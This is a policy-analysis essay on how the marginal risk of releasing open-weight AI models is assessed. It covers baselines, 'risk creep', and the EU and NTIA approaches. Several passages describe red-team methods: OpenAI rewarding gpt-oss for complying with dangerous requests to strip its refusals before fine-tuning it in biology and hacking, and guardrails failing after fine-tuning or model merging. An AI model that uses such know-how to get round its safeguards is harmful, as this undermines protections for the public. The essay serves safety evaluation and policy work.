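The usual method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They noticed that researchers could study the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. Open language models can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, which sounds alarming, but the same information is on the internet. So they ask analysts to take one kind of misuse at a time and work through six steps:

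1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers so far.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever the models add.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

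An open model can write scam emails, but the added risk may be small because an email provider's filter catches a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it. The added risk is larger for fake sexual images of real people, because people retrain open image models to make them and existing defences do little to stop this.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found that four offered no evidence on the fourth step. They don't call those analyses wrong, but an analysis without that evidence can't show whether open models made things worse. The method leaves out scenarios in which AI escapes human control.

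NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, used marginal risk in a 2024 report that the White House had ordered. According to the report's *Background* chapter, a risk of open weights counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from similar closed-weight models, from other technology such as search engines and smaller models, and from existing open-weight models. The last condition makes sense for a regulator, since a ban can't remove copies that people have downloaded. But every release also makes it harder to call the next one dangerous. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute one more.

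In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor them and keep the option of restricting them later. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after their release, so proof that a model was too dangerous to publish might emerge only once the model was public.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could do with them. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about an open-weight model because users can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They played the attacker, which they assumed to be a skilled team that had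 at least a million dollars' worth of computing power but could not have built such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the larger model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without reducing its ability. They then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. For comparison, they chose one closed model, OpenAI's o3, and three open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

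| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Open models | Generally the best of the group; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on outside tests | Not compared |

o3 was a useful yardstick because OpenAI had judged it to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release. Could attackers bring gpt-oss up to High? The company's internal safety group concluded that they couldn't. Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology? On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

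That second answer refers to gpt-oss before the hostile training. The retrained version was usually ahead, but Wallace and colleagues had not retrained its rivals in the same way, so its lead is probably exaggerated. Their limited training data and simple tools bias the results in the opposite direction, because attackers can keep improving on both for as long as copies of the model exist. Some tests also had margins of error several points wide, and the researchers worked for the company that wanted to publish the model.

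Still, this is a better case for a release than a comparison alone, because the High threshold stays the same when DeepSeek releases a new model, and gpt-oss stayed below it. Wallace and colleagues also warn other developers not to rely only on marginal risk, because a series of releases could take open models to high or critical danger "even without any clear step change improvements".

### Ten steps of 5%

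Suppose a developer may publish any model whose risk is no more than 5% above that of the riskiest open model available, and each developer uses the whole allowance. Let the riskiest open model in 2023 have a risk of 100.

| Release | Risk | Increase on the previous release | Increase since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

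If ten releases in a row each raise risk by 5%, every release passes, but total risk rises by 63%. Ten releases aren't many. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key open-weight models, exactly ten of which came out between January 2025 and August 2026. A 5% step is also about as small as the margins of error in OpenAI's tests, so ten developers in a row could each honestly report no measurable increase.

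The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls this "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They want each developer to name its baseline and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

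A fixed baseline stops the creep. If the limit is 5% above the 2023 level, the first release in the table passes and the second fails. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a developer who keeps to an old standard may fall behind others who don't, and that the world's dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Consequential accounting raises another difficulty, because a fixed baseline gives the wrong estimate of a single release's effect. If an eleventh developer publishes a model as dangerous as the tenth developer's, it may add very little risk, and blocking it would not undo the 63% increase. The moving baseline is suited to estimating what one release adds, and the fixed one to showing when the releases together have gone too far. With a cap of 20% above the 2023 level, for example, three successive 5% increases would pass and the fourth would not. But no developer can enforce such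 a cap, because the total depends mostly on other developers.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a moving baseline. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories promise to protect their most powerful models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption is partly reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. But a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology, and the exemption covers more models as open models improve. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. At that pace, a company could stop protecting a model soon after four months. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the Code also lets companies use such comparisons for safeguards against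 misuse.

### Has the norm loosened?

Meta offered the first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it online within weeks. Since then, developers have published the weights of increasingly strong models on purpose, and they refer to one another when they explain why.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models. Eleven months later Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released Inkling. Thinking Machines explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open models. Its researchers followed OpenAI's approach, training a version of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found that version no more dangerous than other open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. Earlier open models helped justify Inkling's release, and one also supplied training data. Axios' *Mira Murati's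 Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training.

In August 2026, Meta argued for open models on competitive grounds. Fortune (2026) reports that it launched a family of small open models, promised to open the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, and published an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg called American open models critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot.

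A developer that always publishes models four months behind the closed frontier will publish a more dangerous model every year without changing its norm, because the frontier advances. More dangerous releases therefore don't prove that standards have slipped. If developers had become bolder relative to the frontier, the gap should have shrunk. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, so if anything it has grown slightly.

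How far open models trail the frontier depends on the test. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may do better on public tests partly because developers can train for them. A developer that relies on public tests could therefore overestimate how dangerous existing open models are and underestimate how much risk its own release adds.

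The order of events also limits how much the American comparisons can explain. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI published its comparison. Z.ai even tightened its terms slightly. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence with almost no conditions. The licence for GLM-5.3, released in August, requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion, though this will not restrain criminals.

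Clear evidence of a loosened norm would be a developer publishing a model that its own earlier rule would have kept closed, and justifying the release by comparison with another developer's model. gpt-oss doesn't fit, since it passed a test against a fixed threshold. Inkling is harder to judge because Thinking Machines hasn't published a fixed limit and describes its post as a high-level framework, not a complete standard. It considers a finding of no added danger "important but not sufficient", and also looked at whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. But without a fixed limit, the acceptable level of risk can rise with every release, including Thinking Machines' own.

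In its July evaluation, Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" in at least one domain before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Filters that run on Meta's servers aren't included when someone downloads a model, so an open version of a similar model would meet the same standard only if its risk were moderate or lower without them.

### What withholding weights costs

Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because otherwise it will leave the field to China. This is a claim about displacement, and whether it is true depends on who is switching models.

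A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company needs a model it can run itself. If a developer withholds one, the hospital will probably choose another open model rather than a closed chatbot. If 90 of 100 such users switch to a model that is 1.5 times as likely to harm them, and the other 10 use no model, withholding raises the total risk to these users by 35% (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35).

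An attacker choosing between two open models cares about capability and hardly at all about safety training, because they can remove the refusals from either one. Safety training in an open model therefore protects ordinary users from accidents but does little against attackers. Withholding a model helps most when it is clearly more capable than anything people can already download. If every attacker switches to a model that is half as useful for an attack, withholding the better one halves the risk, even though displacement is complete.

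An estimate of net effects has to include the benefits of open weights. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open models directly. Developers have also built defences from open models. OpenAI, for example, turned gpt-oss into classifiers that check text against a safety policy.

A company can provide many of the benefits of open weights without publishing them. It can give defenders early access through its own servers, let vetted teams retrain the model there, and let selected researchers inspect the model's internals. Thinking Machines itself recommends these stages. An assessment of a full release should therefore count only the benefits it adds beyond these stages, just as it should count only the risks it adds beyond existing models. Those benefits still include privacy, research by people whom no company would vet, and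 preventing a few companies from controlling the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the last of these the clearest argument for open release. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises her view alongside a September report in which Anthropic called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

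Some supporters of open models are less sure than they were. Lambert, who builds open models, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* in October 2026, after a series of critical software flaws was disclosed. Disclosure of a flaw doesn't show whether an open or a closed model found it. But if open models are about half a year behind at hacking, defenders with access to the best closed models have roughly that long to fix software before attackers can download models with the same skill.

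### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers would need fewer comparisons with existing models if they could release a model that stayed safe when people tried to misuse it. Tests by OpenAI and Thinking Machines both showed that refusals don't survive such attempts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work showing that guardrails can fail after fine-tuning, and that merging a safe model with an unsafe one can make it unsafe.

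A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned, which is harder than getting around its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models after removing biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Thinking Machines summarises this line of research as finding that the models did worse on tests of harmful ability but kept their unrelated skills.

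OpenAI's result with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. A model that lacks a fact may also be able to look it up, or work it out if it is very capable. Web browsing accounted for part of the retrained model's improvement in biology.

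Filtering is also likely to help less against hacking. gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon. These are general weaknesses that developers are trying hard to fix for ordinary customers.

Even good filtering has little effect on total risk if an equally capable unfiltered model is available, because an attacker will use that one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier. The closed frontier is also a moving baseline, and few open models would surpass it because they are months behind. For filtering, the open frontier is the relevant baseline. If the developer of the strongest open model filters it well, the baseline for biology stays at the level of the last unfiltered model, and the next developer cannot cite a new precedent.
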